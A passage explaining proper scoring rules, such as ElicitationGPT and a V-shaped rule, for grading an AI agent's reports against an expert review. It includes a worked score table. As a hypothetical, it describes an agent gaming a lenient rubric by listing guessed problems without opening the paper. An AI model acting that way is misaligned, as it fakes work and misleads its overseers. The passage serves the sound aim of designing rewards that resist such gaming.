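A trainer can break the report into separate claims and score those instead of asking for an overall judgement. Wu and Hartline proposed a way to do this in 2024, called ElicitationGPT. It was developed for students who review each other's homework, where the instructor has also reviewed the same work. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the method.

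A language model reads the instructor's reviews of a batch of submissions and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is right. It then reads the student's review and records whether that review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The program does the same for the instructor's review of that submission and compares the two with a proper scoring rule.

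Applied to papers, one of the points might be that a variable is miscoded. Suppose expert reviews find this problem in 20% of papers. With the V-shaped rule that Lu and colleagues describe, the scores for that point are:

| What the agent's report says | Expert found the problem | Expert found no problem |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is miscoded | 1 | 0.375 |
| The variable is coded correctly | 0 | 0.625 |
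| Nothing about it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that hasn't checked has an expected score of 0.5 whatever it writes, so it gains nothing by guessing. An agent that checks and always agrees with the expert averages 0.7. By contrast, a rubric that gives one point for each problem the expert also found and deducts nothing for false alarms rewards guessing. An agent could list ten possible problems without opening the paper and, if each is present 20% of the time, expect two points.

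The method tolerates some mistakes by the language model. If the model leaves a point off its list, the agent still has no reason to lie about the others. Honesty remains the agent's best strategy as long as the model reverses the meaning of the agent's statements less than half the time. Even if the model reverses them more often, an agent that knows nothing can't expect to do better than by admitting that it doesn't know. These guarantees assume that the model reads the expert's review correctly.

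A rule can encourage honesty and still give scores that people disagree with, because it may treat a trivial point as equal to a serious one. Lu and colleagues therefore look for the proper rule that best matches scores from instructors or a model judge. On peer-grading data, their rule matched these scores more closely than ElicitationGPT did, but they didn't measure how much work their rule encourages. The V-shaped rule gives the strongest incentive for a single investigation, so a rule adjusted to match people's scores may give a weaker one.

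The method still needs an expert's review of the same work and enough similar reviews to estimate how common each problem is. It also can't reward a discovery that the expert missed. If the expert's review doesn't mention the coding of a variable, the agent scores 0.5 on that point even if it has found a real error. If no review in the batch mentions the point, the program doesn't score it.

No such review exists for a question that nobody has answered. The trainer can still ask the agent to include checkable predictions, such as that the result will disappear once a miscoded variable is corrected, or that a second laboratory will find an effect half as large. A scoring rule can then reward those predictions when the new data arrives, even if people still dispute the explanation behind them.
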